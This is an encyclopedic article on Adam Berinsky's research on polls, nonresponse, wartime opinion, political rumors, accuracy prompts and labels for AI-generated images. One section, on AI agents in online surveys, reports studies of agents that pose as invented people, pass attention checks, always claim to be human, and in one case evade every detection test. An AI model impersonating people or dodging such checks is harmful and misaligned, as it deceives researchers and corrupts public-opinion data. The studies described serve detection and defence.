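# Adam Berinsky: career and research on public opinion, political rumors and AI

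## Education, posts and the early books on polls and war

Adam J. Berinsky is an American political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies public opinion and the surveys that measure it. He has worked on polls about welfare, race and war, on political rumors and, since 2023, on AI-generated images and chatbots. Most of this research examines whose opinions polls record and what shapes those opinions, which matters because politicians and journalists treat polls as the voice of the people. According to *Adam J. Berinsky*, a profile by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, his main concern is representation and the communication of public sentiment to political elites.

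Berinsky earned a BA in government from Wesleyan University in 1992 and a PhD from the University of Michigan in 2000. His dissertation, listed in his curriculum vitae as *The Search for the Voice of the People* (Berinsky, 2023), dealt with polls and political representation in the United States. Nancy Burns and Donald Kinder co-chaired it. He taught at Princeton from July 1999 to June 2003, then joined MIT as an assistant professor in July 2003. He received tenure in 2007 and became Mitsui Professor of Political Science in 2017.

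He has also directed the MIT Political Experiments Research Lab since July 2010, as its founding director. MIT's *Adam Berinsky* page lists both posts. He had won support for experiments on national samples as early as 2003, but his first two books rely mostly on polls that other people had designed. After 2010 his work shifted toward his own experiments.

Berinsky won the Warren J. Mitofsky Award, a prize for public opinion research, in 2013. In 2016 he received a Guggenheim fellowship to study how political rumors spread and how to debunk them, according to the American Political Science Association's *Adam J. Berinsky*. His 2025 Carnegie fellowship supports a project called "Fostering an Accurate Information Ecosystem to Mitigate Polarization in the United States." The plan is to combine existing and new ways to reduce misinformation, in partnership with policymakers and social media platforms,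 according to Carnegie Corporation's *Adam J. Berinsky*.

### Samples, experiments and effect sizes

A poll questions a few thousand people to describe millions. The safest way to do this is with a random sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of being selected. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) shows how much work this takes. The polling company SSRS sampled addresses and mailed invitations to an online survey. It then mailed a paper questionnaire to people who had not responded, and offered a telephone line throughout. Of the 5,511 people who took part, 2,473 answered online, 2,694 on paper and 344 by phone, so a web survey alone would have missed many of them.

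A quota sample is cheaper. The pollster decides how many people to interview from each group, such as women, people over 50 or Southerners, and interviewers take whoever is willing until each quota is full. The totals can look right even when the people in each group are unusually educated or unusually easy to find at home.

Even a perfect sample shows only which opinions go together. To learn what causes an opinion, researchers run survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to see different material and then compare their answers. For example, half the respondents might read a correction of a false claim while the other half do not. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in other respects, so a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the correction.

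Researchers often express such differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance between each answer and the average answer. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 and a message moves the average by 5 points, the effect is 0.2 SD. Effects on a 7-point scale can be expressed in the same unit, which makes studies easier to compare.

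### *Silent Voices* and the people who say "don't know"

Berinsky's first book, *Silent Voices* (2004), is about people who answer "don't know" or skip a question in a survey they otherwise complete, which survey researchers call item nonresponse. Pollsters commonly leave these responses out when they calculate percentages. Berinsky called the resulting flaw "exclusion bias," which *Silent Voices* (2005), a review of the book, cites him as defining as the exclusion of the preferences of people who say they don't know where they stand on the issues of the day.

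Berinsky argued that polls can misrepresent public opinion because some people find survey questions harder to answer than others do. Respondents must work out what they think, which is harder for those with little political information, and they must be willing to say it to a stranger. If the people who find this hardest also hold different opinions from everyone else, leaving them out biases the result. Berinsky was responding to the political scientist Sidney Verba, who had argued that surveys avoid the bias of voting, donating and writing to Congress, all of which favor people with money, time and education. Verba's reasoning was that the pollster comes to the citizen and answering requires no resources.

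On social welfare, the main obstacle to answering poll questions is the effort of forming an opinion. Poorer people have more to gain from government programs, but they tend to have fewer of the resources that make it easy to turn a general leaning into an answer about policy. Berinsky concluded that polls therefore understate support for the welfare state. Laurison (2015), in *The willingness to state an opinion*, later also found that lower-income people say "don't know" more often than others, even allowing for education. He explains this somewhat differently from Berinsky, because he thinks income affects whether people feel entitled to have political opinions at all.

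In sixty years of polls asking Americans to name the country's most important problem, roughly 11% of answers were "don't know" or "no opinion", compared with 4% that named social welfare (London School of Economics blog, 2023).

A modest number of silent respondents can reverse a majority. In an invented example, a pollster asks 1,000 people about a new benefit. Of the 800 who answer, 384 are in favor and 416 against, so the poll is reported as 52% opposed. The other 200, mostly poorer people, say "don't know," but would have split 130 to 70 in favor if they had settled on an answer. Counting them would produce a majority in favor, 514 to 486.

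Nobody observes the 130 and the 70, but they can be estimated from the answers of people who resemble the silent respondents in traits such as income, education and party. This method fails if people keep quiet because of their opinion, since two people with the same traits may then differ in that opinion.

This seems most likely on questions about race, which Berinsky (1999) studied in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* while still a graduate student. He used the 1992 National Election Study, a large academic survey. One question was whether the federal government should see to it that Black and white children attend the same schools. Interviewers first asked respondents whether they had been concerned enough about the issue to favor one side, and only those who said yes gave a position. The other 35.3% gave none. Berinsky suspected that many of them opposed the policy and feared sounding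 racist. He added that some might have had legitimate objections and worried that others would misread them.

To test the suspicion he estimated two equations together, a method called a bivariate probit selection model:

- Willingness to answer = measured influences on answering + *u*
- Support for the policy = measured influences on support + *e*

A respondent answers if the first total is above zero and supports the policy if the second is. The researcher sees whether people support the policy only if they answer. The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything the survey did not measure, and the key quantity is their correlation, ρ (rho). If ρ is zero, whether people answer is unrelated to their opinion once the measured influences are accounted for. If ρ is positive, the unmeasured factors that make people willing to answer also make them more likely to be supporters, so those who don't answer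 include more opponents than their measured traits would suggest.

Berinsky estimated ρ at 0.753, with a standard error of 0.224, well above zero. When he used the model to predict the whole sample's opinions, estimated support for government action on school integration fell from 49.4% to 35.9%. The general pattern held in the 1990 and 1994 surveys.

No one can check that 35.9% against a true figure, so Berinsky tested the method on the November 1989 New York mayoral election between David Dinkins, a Black candidate, and Rudolph Giuliani, a white one. A poll by ABC News and the *Daily News*, which finished the day before the vote, had Dinkins at 45.9% and Giuliani at 35.4%, with 14.0% undecided. Excluding undecided voters and minor candidates, Dinkins had 56.4%. He received 51.2% of the two-candidate vote. An ordinary model of the poll predicted 55.3%, while the selection model predicted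 51.8%. The selection model's estimate was lower because it assigned Giuliani more of the older and Jewish voters who had been reluctant to name a candidate.

The match is impressive, but it comes from one election, and a late swing to Giuliani would have produced the same gap between poll and result. The method also requires a variable that affects whether people answer but has no separate effect on what they think. For New York, Berinsky used how certain people were to vote. If that certainty was separately related to support for Dinkins or Giuliani, the estimate would be off. The size of the silent group also depends partly on the pollster. On the schools question, for example, people could opt out before being asked to take a side. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, examined what happens when pollsters offer a "don't know" option on policy questions.

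The missing answers lean left on welfare and right on school integration, so no standard adjustment can correct for both. A pollster has to know why people don't answer questions on a particular subject before guessing what they would have said.

### *In Time of War* and the old quota polls

*Silent Voices* also has a section on war. Berinsky's second book, *In Time of War* (2009), is entirely about war, and its focus shifts from who gets heard to where opinions come from. Berinsky argues that most people know too little about a war to weigh its benefits against its costs. They rely instead on loyalties to party and ethnic group, and on elite cues, which are signals from politicians that show citizens which position their side takes. His argument challenges a familiar theory that citizens do weigh benefits against costs, so that support falls as soldiers die.

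These theories predict different things about people who follow politics closely. If events drive opinion, the same news should tend to move attentive Democrats and Republicans in the same direction. If politicians drive it, the two groups should move apart when party leaders disagree and closer together when the leaders agree, because attentive people are the ones who hear them.

World War II offers both conditions within a few years, but the polls from that time were in poor shape. Berinsky and the political scientist Eric Schickler spent years recovering them. *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, by Berinsky, Powell and colleagues, describes more than 400 national polls from 1936 to 1945, with miscoded answers and incomplete codebooks. All were quota samples. George Gallup wanted to predict elections, so he sampled groups according to how much they voted. His December 1940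 poll was 33% women, 3% African American and 12% Southern, while the census put those groups at 50%, 9% and 25% of adults. Interviewers added further bias because they could choose whom to approach within their quotas. Almost 30% of a typical Gallup sample had been to college, compared with about 11% of the population.

The researchers corrected the samples by counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If the 1940 poll were weighted by sex alone, each woman would count as 50/33, or about 1.5 people, and each man as 50/67, or about 0.75. The researchers instead weighted combinations of traits, such as Southern women with a given level of education, and took the population shares from the census. Berinsky had set out this strategy in *American Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s* (2006).

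Weighting raised the estimated share of Democrats by 4 points on average, largely because Gallup had interviewed so few Southerners. It never changed estimated support for the military draft by more than half a point. Southerners were more in favor of using force and women less so, and Gallup had interviewed too few of both, so the two errors roughly canceled. Both series rose and fell in almost the same way with or without weights.

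Weights cannot correct every bias. If the Southern women whom interviewers approached differed from other Southern women of similar education, counting them twice only repeats the error. Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues (2020), in a short book on weighting that grew out of the project, acknowledge that such methods depend on assumptions that no one can fully test. Others have still used the data. *Historical Public Opinion*, Schickler's page on the project, directs readers to the corrected files at the Roper Center, a polling archive. *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* applies Berinsky's techniques to a magazine's huge mail-in poll, famous for wrongly pointing to Franklin Roosevelt's defeat.

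The wartime results fit the account of elite cues. Before Pearl Harbor, when the parties were divided, Democrats who paid close attention to politics were more willing to risk war to help the Allies, while Republicans became less willing the more attention they paid. After December 1941, leaders of both parties backed the war, and better-informed citizens supported the administration's policies more than less-informed ones did, whatever their politics. American deaths were rising throughout this second period, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public withdraws its support as deaths increase, though a little less so if people thought the country was winning.

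American leaders stayed divided over the Iraq war. Republicans in Washington backed it strongly and Democrats were mixed, and the public split the same way, according to Good Authority's *Public Opinion Dynamics during Wartime*, which draws on Berinsky's 2007 article. The political scientist Gary Jacobson, quoted in another Good Authority post, found that Republicans who did not believe Iraq had weapons of mass destruction supported the war more than Democrats who did, which suggests how strong party loyalty was.

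But few prominent Democrats spoke against the war before it began, so it isn't obvious whose lead Democratic voters were following. Berinsky argues that they took their cue from President Bush and adopted the opposite position. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino, whose work The Monkey Cage's *Partisan Identity and Foreign Policy* discusses, point instead to foreign leaders, whose opposition was widely reported in the American news. Both explanations rely on cues, but if a cue can come from an opponent or from abroad as easily as from one's own side, it is harder to say in advance what evidence would count against the theory.

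Berinsky also tested directly whether knowing the death toll affects support for a war. In 2004 he won a grant for a survey experiment on knowledge of casualty rates. The experiment gave some respondents the true number of American soldiers killed in Iraq and compared their support for the war with that of people who did not receive it. If citizens weigh casualties when deciding whether to support a war, an accurate death toll should change some minds, but learning the figure made no measurable difference.

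This is better evidence than a correlation because who got the information was chosen at random, but the test is narrow. Many people already had a fair idea of the toll. When Pew Research Center offered four ranges in June 2005, 54% picked the right one, 24% guessed too high and 17% too low. A correction cannot do much to people who are already right, and the effects of correcting high and low guesses may cancel out in the average. Reading one number in a survey is also different from seeing months of news about funerals.

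Reviewers mostly admired the book. Paul Brewer, in a review quoted by the University of Chicago Press, wanted its core to be required reading for courses on opinion and foreign policy. The critic in the Times Higher Education review *In Time of War* objected that Berinsky neglected what polls can't capture. World War II demanded far more of ordinary citizens than Iraq, which demanded little, and similar patterns in survey answers may hide that difference. Charles Homans later drew on the book when he wrote about American attitudes to conflict in the Middle East for the *New York Times Magazine*, according to MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War*.

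### The dispute over casualties and success

The main rival account came from Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, who held that the public will tolerate casualties as long as it expects to win. Reifler and Gelpi defend that thesis against critics in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*. The three developed it in a 2009 book, *Paying the Human Costs of War* (Princeton University Press), which argues that people will accept heavy casualties if they expect success but will abandon a war over light ones if they expect failure. The idea reached the White House through Feaver, who joined the National Security Council staff in 2005 and helped draft the administration's plan for victory in Iraq.

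Berinsky doubted that expecting success in a war leads people to support it. In a June 2005 comment in *Iraq the Vote*, on the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2005), he called perceived success "just another indicator of war support." On this view, people who like the war will tell pollsters that it is going well, so a statistical model will appear to show that expecting success produces support, when both come from the same loyalty. He found the rival approach interesting for tracking opinion over time and praised its treatment of Vietnam, but he objected to using it to explain why people differ at a single moment.

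The argument resumed that December, when Mystery Pollster (2005) collected the papers on each side and Gelpi and Berinsky both joined the comments. The blogger disclosed a friendship with Reifler but found Berinsky more persuasive, partly because confidence in success ranged from 37% to 64% depending on how a pollster defined success. That range suggests that many people had no settled view of it.

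Gelpi replied that if expectations of success merely reflected loyalty to Bush, they should stop predicting tolerance for casualties when Bush's supporters and opponents are analyzed separately. He found that the link held among Republicans, Democrats, people who approved of Bush and people who disapproved, and that the model fit disapprovers better than approvers. This weakens the charge that party loyalty explains everything, but it doesn't resolve the problem, because people within each party can also like or dislike the war and shade their forecasts to match.

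Gelpi had also used a model that estimates influence in both directions at once, and reported that the influence ran from success to casualty tolerance. Berinsky answered that such models depend heavily on assumptions about which variables affect only one side of the relationship. He was right, and the same caution applies to the selection models in his own early work on silence.

Berinsky and Gelpi's team disagreed partly because they measured different things. Berinsky asked whether people supported the war. Gelpi and his colleagues asked how many deaths people would accept, reasoning that presidents can usually start a war but struggle to sustain one. A person might regret the invasion and still want to complete the mission.

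Later scholars still disagree about how casualties affect support for war. Althaus and colleagues (2014) note that support does tend to fall as American deaths rise, and they sort researchers into those who see a general effect of casualties, those who think it depends on success or other conditions, and those, including Berinsky, who find none. But in Berinsky's account, losses can still affect opinion indirectly by dividing politicians, whose division then spreads to voters. Total support may therefore fall as deaths rise, even if few citizens keep track of the death toll.

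Baum and Groeling (2010) offer a compromise in *Reality Asserts Itself*. They argue that leaders can shape how people see a war at its start, when they know more than the public, but that events have more influence as information accumulates. That seems the most plausible reading of Iraq, where both sides could cite evidence from different stages of the war.

Gelpi and Berinsky agreed on how to make progress. Berinsky wrote in the 2005 exchange that "experiments are almost certainly the way to go," though he wasn't sure what they would look like.

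## Online surveys and experiments on political rumors

By 2010 Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) gave Berinsky a cheap way to run the kind of experiments he had called for. People used the website to do small paid tasks, such as classifying pictures, and researchers had begun posting surveys there. A five-minute survey cost at most 55 cents per person, compared with at least $10 from the commercial firms Berinsky had worked with. But researchers knew little about who the workers were or whether their answers could be trusted.

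### Testing Mechanical Turk

For *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research* (2012), Berinsky, Huber and Lenz surveyed 551 American workers in early 2010. They compared the workers with a high-quality online panel and a national sample interviewed face to face.

| | MTurk workers | Online panel | Face-to-face sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 32.3 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
| Years of education | 14.9 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
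| Black | 4.4% | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| No religion | 41.8% | 13.1% | 26.9% |
| Renting their home | 52.7% | 14.3% | 32% |
| Ideology (7 = strong conservative) | 3.39 | 4.30 | 4.24 |

The workers were more liberal and much younger than the public, so a poll of them would give a poor estimate of national opinion. But they were more representative of the country than the students many experiments relied on.

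A skewed sample is less of a problem for an experiment than for a poll, because random assignment makes the groups within the sample comparable. The skew distorts the result only if the treatment affects some kinds of people differently from others. Suppose a message moves people under 40 by 10 points and older people by 2. The average effect is 8.4 points in a sample that is 80% young, but 5.2 points in a population that is 40% young.

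Berinsky, Huber and Lenz checked for such distortion by repeating three known experiments. In one, they asked half the respondents whether the country spent too little on "welfare" and the other half whether it spent too little on "assistance to the poor." Only 17% of workers said yes for welfare, compared with 55% for assistance to the poor. This 38-point gap was close to the 44-point gap in that year's General Social Survey, a national face-to-face survey.

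In the second experiment, a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and workers chose between a program with a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. The certain option was chosen by 74% of workers when the outcomes were described as lives saved and by 38% when they were described as deaths. The figures in the original student sample were 72% and 22%, so the workers showed the same reversal in a weaker form. The third experiment added a measure of appetite for risk, and its results also closely matched the published ones.

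Workers also seemed attentive. After reading a news story, 60% could identify the office held by a person in it, compared with 49% and 46% on two commercial panels. Few were professional survey takers at that point. Across seven of the researchers' studies, 70% of the 1,574 participants took part in only one. But Berinsky and colleagues warned that this could change as more researchers used the site.

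### Screeners

Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it doesn't really receive the treatment. If a correction moves readers by 10 points and 30% of respondents don't read it, the measured effect falls to 7 points. Researchers identify these respondents with screeners, which are questions with a prescribed answer. A typical screener starts with a question about which websites people visit when a big news story breaks, but a few lines later includes an instruction to ignore the question and tick two particular boxes to show that they have read this far.

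Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances advised against deleting respondents who fail screener questions, which test attention, in a 2014 article, "Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?" Passing is related to politically relevant traits, so deleting those who fail changes whose opinions the study describes, much as leaving out "don't know" answers does in a poll. A single screener is also a crude measure, since an attentive person can slip once and a careless one can get lucky. The three recommended asking several screeners and reporting results separately for people with low, medium and high attention. Readers can then see how the treatment affects people who notice it and how much effect it would have in a less attentive public. In *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents* (2015), they explain to a general audience that new technology makes opinion data cheap but raises the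 risk of "shirker respondents."

### AI agents that answer surveys

Screeners test whether a respondent can follow a written instruction, which language models do very well. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys in the character of an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When told to type one answer if it was human and another if it was a language model, it gave the human answer every time. The agent's answers were also consistent with one another. Its older characters, for instance, were more likely to own their homes and reported spending no time at children's sporting events. The paper won one of PNAS's 2026 Cozzarelli Prizes, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

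The paper proved that such an agent can exist, but not how many are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that finishing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behavior over time. They also say that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't test the claims. The journal rejected their letter. One of the five works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but their distinction between finishing a survey and keeping up an account is sound.

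*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) provided better evidence of how common AI agents are in online surveys. The team tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests that caught AI agents also caught many humans, but five worked well. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of these five, while all the commercial AI agents with simple instructions failed at least one. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among workers recruited through MTurk.

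The MTurk figure comes from just 100 people, and some of the flagged respondents may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers. Even so, their responses changed the result of a question about how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer statistically different from the in-person average.

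An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that escaped detection. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for humans, and cost $6.23 to run, while the payment was only $1. Nobody could make money with it, but someone who wanted to distort a political poll might be willing to pay that much.

Another analysis, funded by Prolific, found an even lower rate on most platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 firms as AI-generated, but about 16% of those from a thirteenth.

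People who use chatbots to help with their own answers are a separate and possibly larger problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Ordinary fraud also persists. The researcher Leib Litman traced many apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

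Amazon closed MTurk permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). The 2012 findings therefore describe a pool of workers that no longer exists, but researchers can still test any successor the same way, by comparing its samples with better ones and repeating known experiments. AI agents of this kind came too late to affect Berinsky's rumor experiments in the 2010s.

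### Do people believe the rumors they endorse?

A political rumor is an unsupported claim about politics that gains acceptance as people pass it on. Many Americans endorse such rumors in polls, but some may do so because they dislike a politician, not because they believe the rumor. Researchers call this expressive responding. If it is common, polls exaggerate how misinformed people are, and correcting the facts would achieve little.

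Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, tested whether people who endorse political rumors sincerely believe them, using one rumor popular on each side. He asked Republicans whether Barack Obama was a Muslim, and Democrats whether members of the federal government were complicit in the September 11 attacks. In each of several experiments, a random group received a treatment meant to discourage insincere answers, such as an appeal to answer honestly. If many people had been pretending, endorsement should have dropped in that group. It hardly changed, though there was slightly more evidence of pretending among Democrats.

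A null result like this can mean that people were sincere or that the treatment was too weak. Someone who enjoys insulting the president in a survey may keep doing so even when asked to answer honestly.

Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks got around that difficulty by showing people photographs of the crowds at Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017 and asking which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans picked the obviously smaller Trump crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. That gap is hard to explain except as cheerleading. But nobody can see from a photograph whether Obama is secretly a Muslim, so people can sincerely believe that rumor, whereas few could sincerely believe the smaller crowd was larger.

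The gap between the parties also shrank by about 80% when researchers paid people both for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The original answers may have been biased guesses rather than lies. A Republican asked about unemployment under a Democratic president may have no figure in mind and guess that it is high because the president seems bad at the job. Money could make the same person think harder and remember a relative who found work easily. People make biased guesses outside surveys too.

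Researchers find different amounts of expressive responding on different subjects. It inflated differences between the parties by about 50–60% when Americans sorted statements into facts and opinions, according to Reichman University's *Less Partisan but No More Competent*. For the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, Graham and Yair (2023) found almost none in one set of tests. No estimate among Republicans was larger than two percentage points, and three of the five were in the opposite direction from what expressive responding would produce. Across 44 American studies, treatments designed to reduce expressive responding narrowed an already modest average gap between the parties' beliefs by roughly a quarter, from about 19% of the answer scale to about 14%.

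Malka and Adelman review this literature in *Expressive Survey Responding* and call the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters "limited and ambiguous." Berinsky's conclusion is therefore fairly well supported for rumors like those he tested, though not for every factual question that divides the parties.

### Correcting the "death panels" rumor

In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president in 2008, wrote that Obama's health care plan would make sick and disabled people face a "death panel" of officials who would decide whether they deserved care. The plan contained no such panel, but one provision would have paid doctors for voluntary conversations with patients about end-of-life care. That month, Pew Research Center found that 30% of Americans who had heard the claim thought it was true, 50% thought it was false, and 20% did not know.

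Berinsky used the rumor in online survey experiments in 2010 and published the results in "Rumors and Health Care Reform" (2017). Some respondents read the rumor alone. Others read it followed by a correction, and Berinsky varied whether the correction came from a nonpartisan source, a Democrat or a Republican. The Republican's correction worked best, and it worked on people of both parties.

Berinsky argues that people judge a speaker by what the speaker stands to gain. Democrats are expected to defend a Democratic bill, but a Republican who defends part of it is helping the other side, which suggests that the facts support the defense. This is related to the elite cues in *In Time of War*, but here the cue persuades people because it goes against the speaker's interest.

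The experiments also showed two limits on correction. Respondents who went over the rumor again became more likely to accept it. Psychologists attribute this to fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind, because people tend to mistake familiar claims for true ones. The benefit of the corrections also faded by the time Berinsky questioned people again, which may be because people remember a vivid phrase like "death panel" longer than they remember who denied it.

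Berinsky inferred that debunking a rumor could help to spread it. Later experiments make this seem less likely. *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments, with 1,718 people in total, on correcting false claims that were new to the participants. A week later, people who had read the corrections held no stronger misconceptions than people who had never seen the claims. Repeating a rumor without correcting it seems to strengthen it, but a clear correction can apparently mention the rumor without doing harm.

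The advantage of an unlikely source is also less general than the death panels result suggests. In *Processing Political Misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2017) corrected false statements that Trump made during the 2016 campaign and varied which party the correction came from. The source made relatively little difference. People's opinion of Trump mattered more, perhaps because it was already so firm. In another experiment in the same article, Trump's supporters believed the false statements less after a correction but did not change how they planned to vote.

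### *Political Rumors* and the undecided

Berinsky brought this research together in his third book, *Political Rumors* (2023). He argues that a general tendency to see conspiracies and strong attachment to a party both make people accept rumors. The tendency to see conspiracies helps explain why someone who accepts one rumor often accepts unrelated ones. Party attachment determines which rumors appeal to them, so Republicans were more open to rumors about death panels and Democrats to rumors about the Bush administration and September 11.

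People with both traits are hard to persuade, and Berinsky argues that efforts against misinformation should give as much attention to people who are unsure. In the Pew poll on death panels, there were two undecided people for every three believers. Undecided people should be easier to reach because they have no position to defend. Their uncertainty also does some harm, because a public that doesn't know whether a basic claim about a law is true will struggle to judge the law or the politicians who wrote it. In *Silent Voices*, Berinsky had treated "don't know" as a missing opinion that pollsters should try to recover, but in *Political Rumors* he treats it as a sign that a rumor has partly succeeded.

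The book recommends paying as much attention to who delivers a correction as to what it says. The best messengers are politicians whom believers would expect to support the rumor. But these politicians have the least reason to speak, because a Republican who debunks a claim that Republican voters like may lose votes. Berinsky recognizes that political leaders often spread false claims themselves and fail to correct them. The advice is therefore psychologically sound but hard to put into practice.

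Believers and the undecided may also be harder to tell apart than the book's strategy requires. Political Science Now's *Measuring Misperceptions?* describes research by Matthew Graham, who asked people how certain they were of various false claims and then asked again later. Even those who had reported 100% certainty often changed their answers. Their answers were about as unstable on climate change and vaccine side effects as on the apolitical question of whether electrons are larger than atoms. Graham concludes that such answers are mistaken guesses more than firm beliefs. If that is true of rumors too, many apparent believers are closer to being undecided, which makes them easier to persuade but makes the surveys that count them less reliable.

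### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether what they are reading is true. Unlike a correction, it can be used on any claim, including one that nobody has checked yet. The idea is that people often share false news because they are thinking about something else, such as whether it will amuse their friends, and would hold back if they stopped to judge whether it was true.

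In *Understanding and Combatting Misinformation Across 16 Countries on Six Continents*, Arechar, Allen, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) showed 34,286 people true and false headlines about COVID-19. One group judged whether the headlines were accurate, and another said whether they would share them. A third group answered the sharing question after rating the accuracy of a single headline on another subject. A fourth answered it after reading brief tips on spotting false news. Both the rating task and the tips generally improved the quality of what people were willing to share. In every country, people who reasoned more analytically were better at telling true headlines from false ones.

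Accuracy prompts have small effects. In *Accuracy Prompts Are a Replicable and Generalizable Approach for Reducing the Spread of Misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their group's experiments, which had 26,863 participants in total. Prompts reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise share a false headline, about 27 would share it after a prompt.

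Critics think the effect of accuracy prompts may be even smaller. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated an earlier COVID-19 experiment and found no significant effect among their first 701 participants. After adding 882 more, they found a small but significant effect. A study of a few hundred people can easily miss an effect of this size, so the first result is weak evidence that prompts do nothing, but it does show that a single prompt should be expected to achieve little.

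All these studies asked what people would share, which may differ from what they do share. Lin, Garro, Wernerfelt and colleagues, including Berinsky, used advertisements to show accuracy reminders to Facebook and Twitter users in *Reducing Misinformation Sharing at Scale Using Digital Accuracy Prompt Ads* (2024). In the Facebook trial, which had about 33 million participants, a reminder made users who had shared misinformation in the previous week 2.6% less likely to share more in the following hour. If 50 in every 1,000 of these users would otherwise have shared misinformation in that hour, the reminder would stop about one of them. On Twitter, three reminders a day for more than a week made similar users 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share low-quality content.

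A platform can show such reminders to millions of people at almost no cost, so even a tiny effect may be worthwhile. The Twitter trial also suggests that repeated reminders keep working for at least several days. Neither trial shows that the habit lasts after the reminders stop.

The effects of teaching people in advance how misinformation works may last longer. Maertens and colleagues (2025) tested such lessons in five experiments with 11,759 people, reported in *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation*. Text and video lessons could still help after a month, while the effects of games tended to wear off sooner. The benefits faded largely because people forgot the lessons, and reminders made them last longer.

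## Experiments on labels for AI-generated images

By 2023 anyone could use AI tools to make a realistic picture of an event that never happened, and companies such as TikTok and Google were starting to label such pictures. Berinsky, who had already tested corrections and accuracy prompts, joined Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein and David Rand, all then at MIT, to work out what the labels should say. That November they published the policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023).

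### What a label is for

The brief separates two goals. A process-based label says how content was made, for example "AI-generated," whether or not it could fool anyone. A harm-based label warns that content may mislead, however it was made. (The brief calls this second goal "impact-based.") The two goals call for labels on different content, as the brief's examples show:

| | Made with AI | Made without AI |
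|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | A generated video of an event that never occurred; a photo with one person's face swapped for another's | Real footage cut so that it appears out of context; a real picture with a false caption |
| **Not misleading** | Digital art generated from a written prompt; a family photo with strangers removed from the background | A drawing made by hand on a touchscreen; a photo with its brightness adjusted |

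Process-based labels apply to all AI-generated images, including art and family photos that aren't misleading. They don't cover a real picture with a false caption, which can do as much damage as a generated one. Harm-based labels apply to misleading images whether or not they were made with AI, but somebody has to decide what is misleading.

That difficulty is one reason to prefer process-based labels. It may be easier to establish how an image was made than whether a claim is true, and people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral statement about software. But AI images are also hard to identify, because people who want to deceive won't volunteer that they used AI, and detection programs give only probabilities and can miss new kinds of fakes. A camera or program can attach a signed record of origin to each image it creates, but this works only if many companies adopt the same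 standard.

The wording of a label also matters. Epstein, Rand and others had asked people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China to match nine possible terms to twenty types of content. People linked "AI-generated" to content made with AI, misleading or not, and "manipulated" to misleading content, however it was made. But they also said that either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had taken place, which suggested that even a neutral label would affect whether people believed the content.

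Fact-checking labels on some false headlines can make unlabeled headlines look more credible, because readers assume that someone has checked them. In the brief, Wittenberg and colleagues also warned that AI labels might produce a similar "implied authenticity effect," in which unlabeled fakes pass for real photographs.

### The *PNAS Nexus* experiments

Berinsky and his colleagues, now including Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski, were already testing labels in two survey experiments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), published in *PNAS Nexus*, reports the results. The researchers used AI images that had circulated online and that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The claims included one that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while being arrested in New York and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism.

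Each person saw one post and said how likely they were to share it, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then answered unrelated questions, to take their minds off the post, before rating how much they believed its claim. All answers were on five-point scales.

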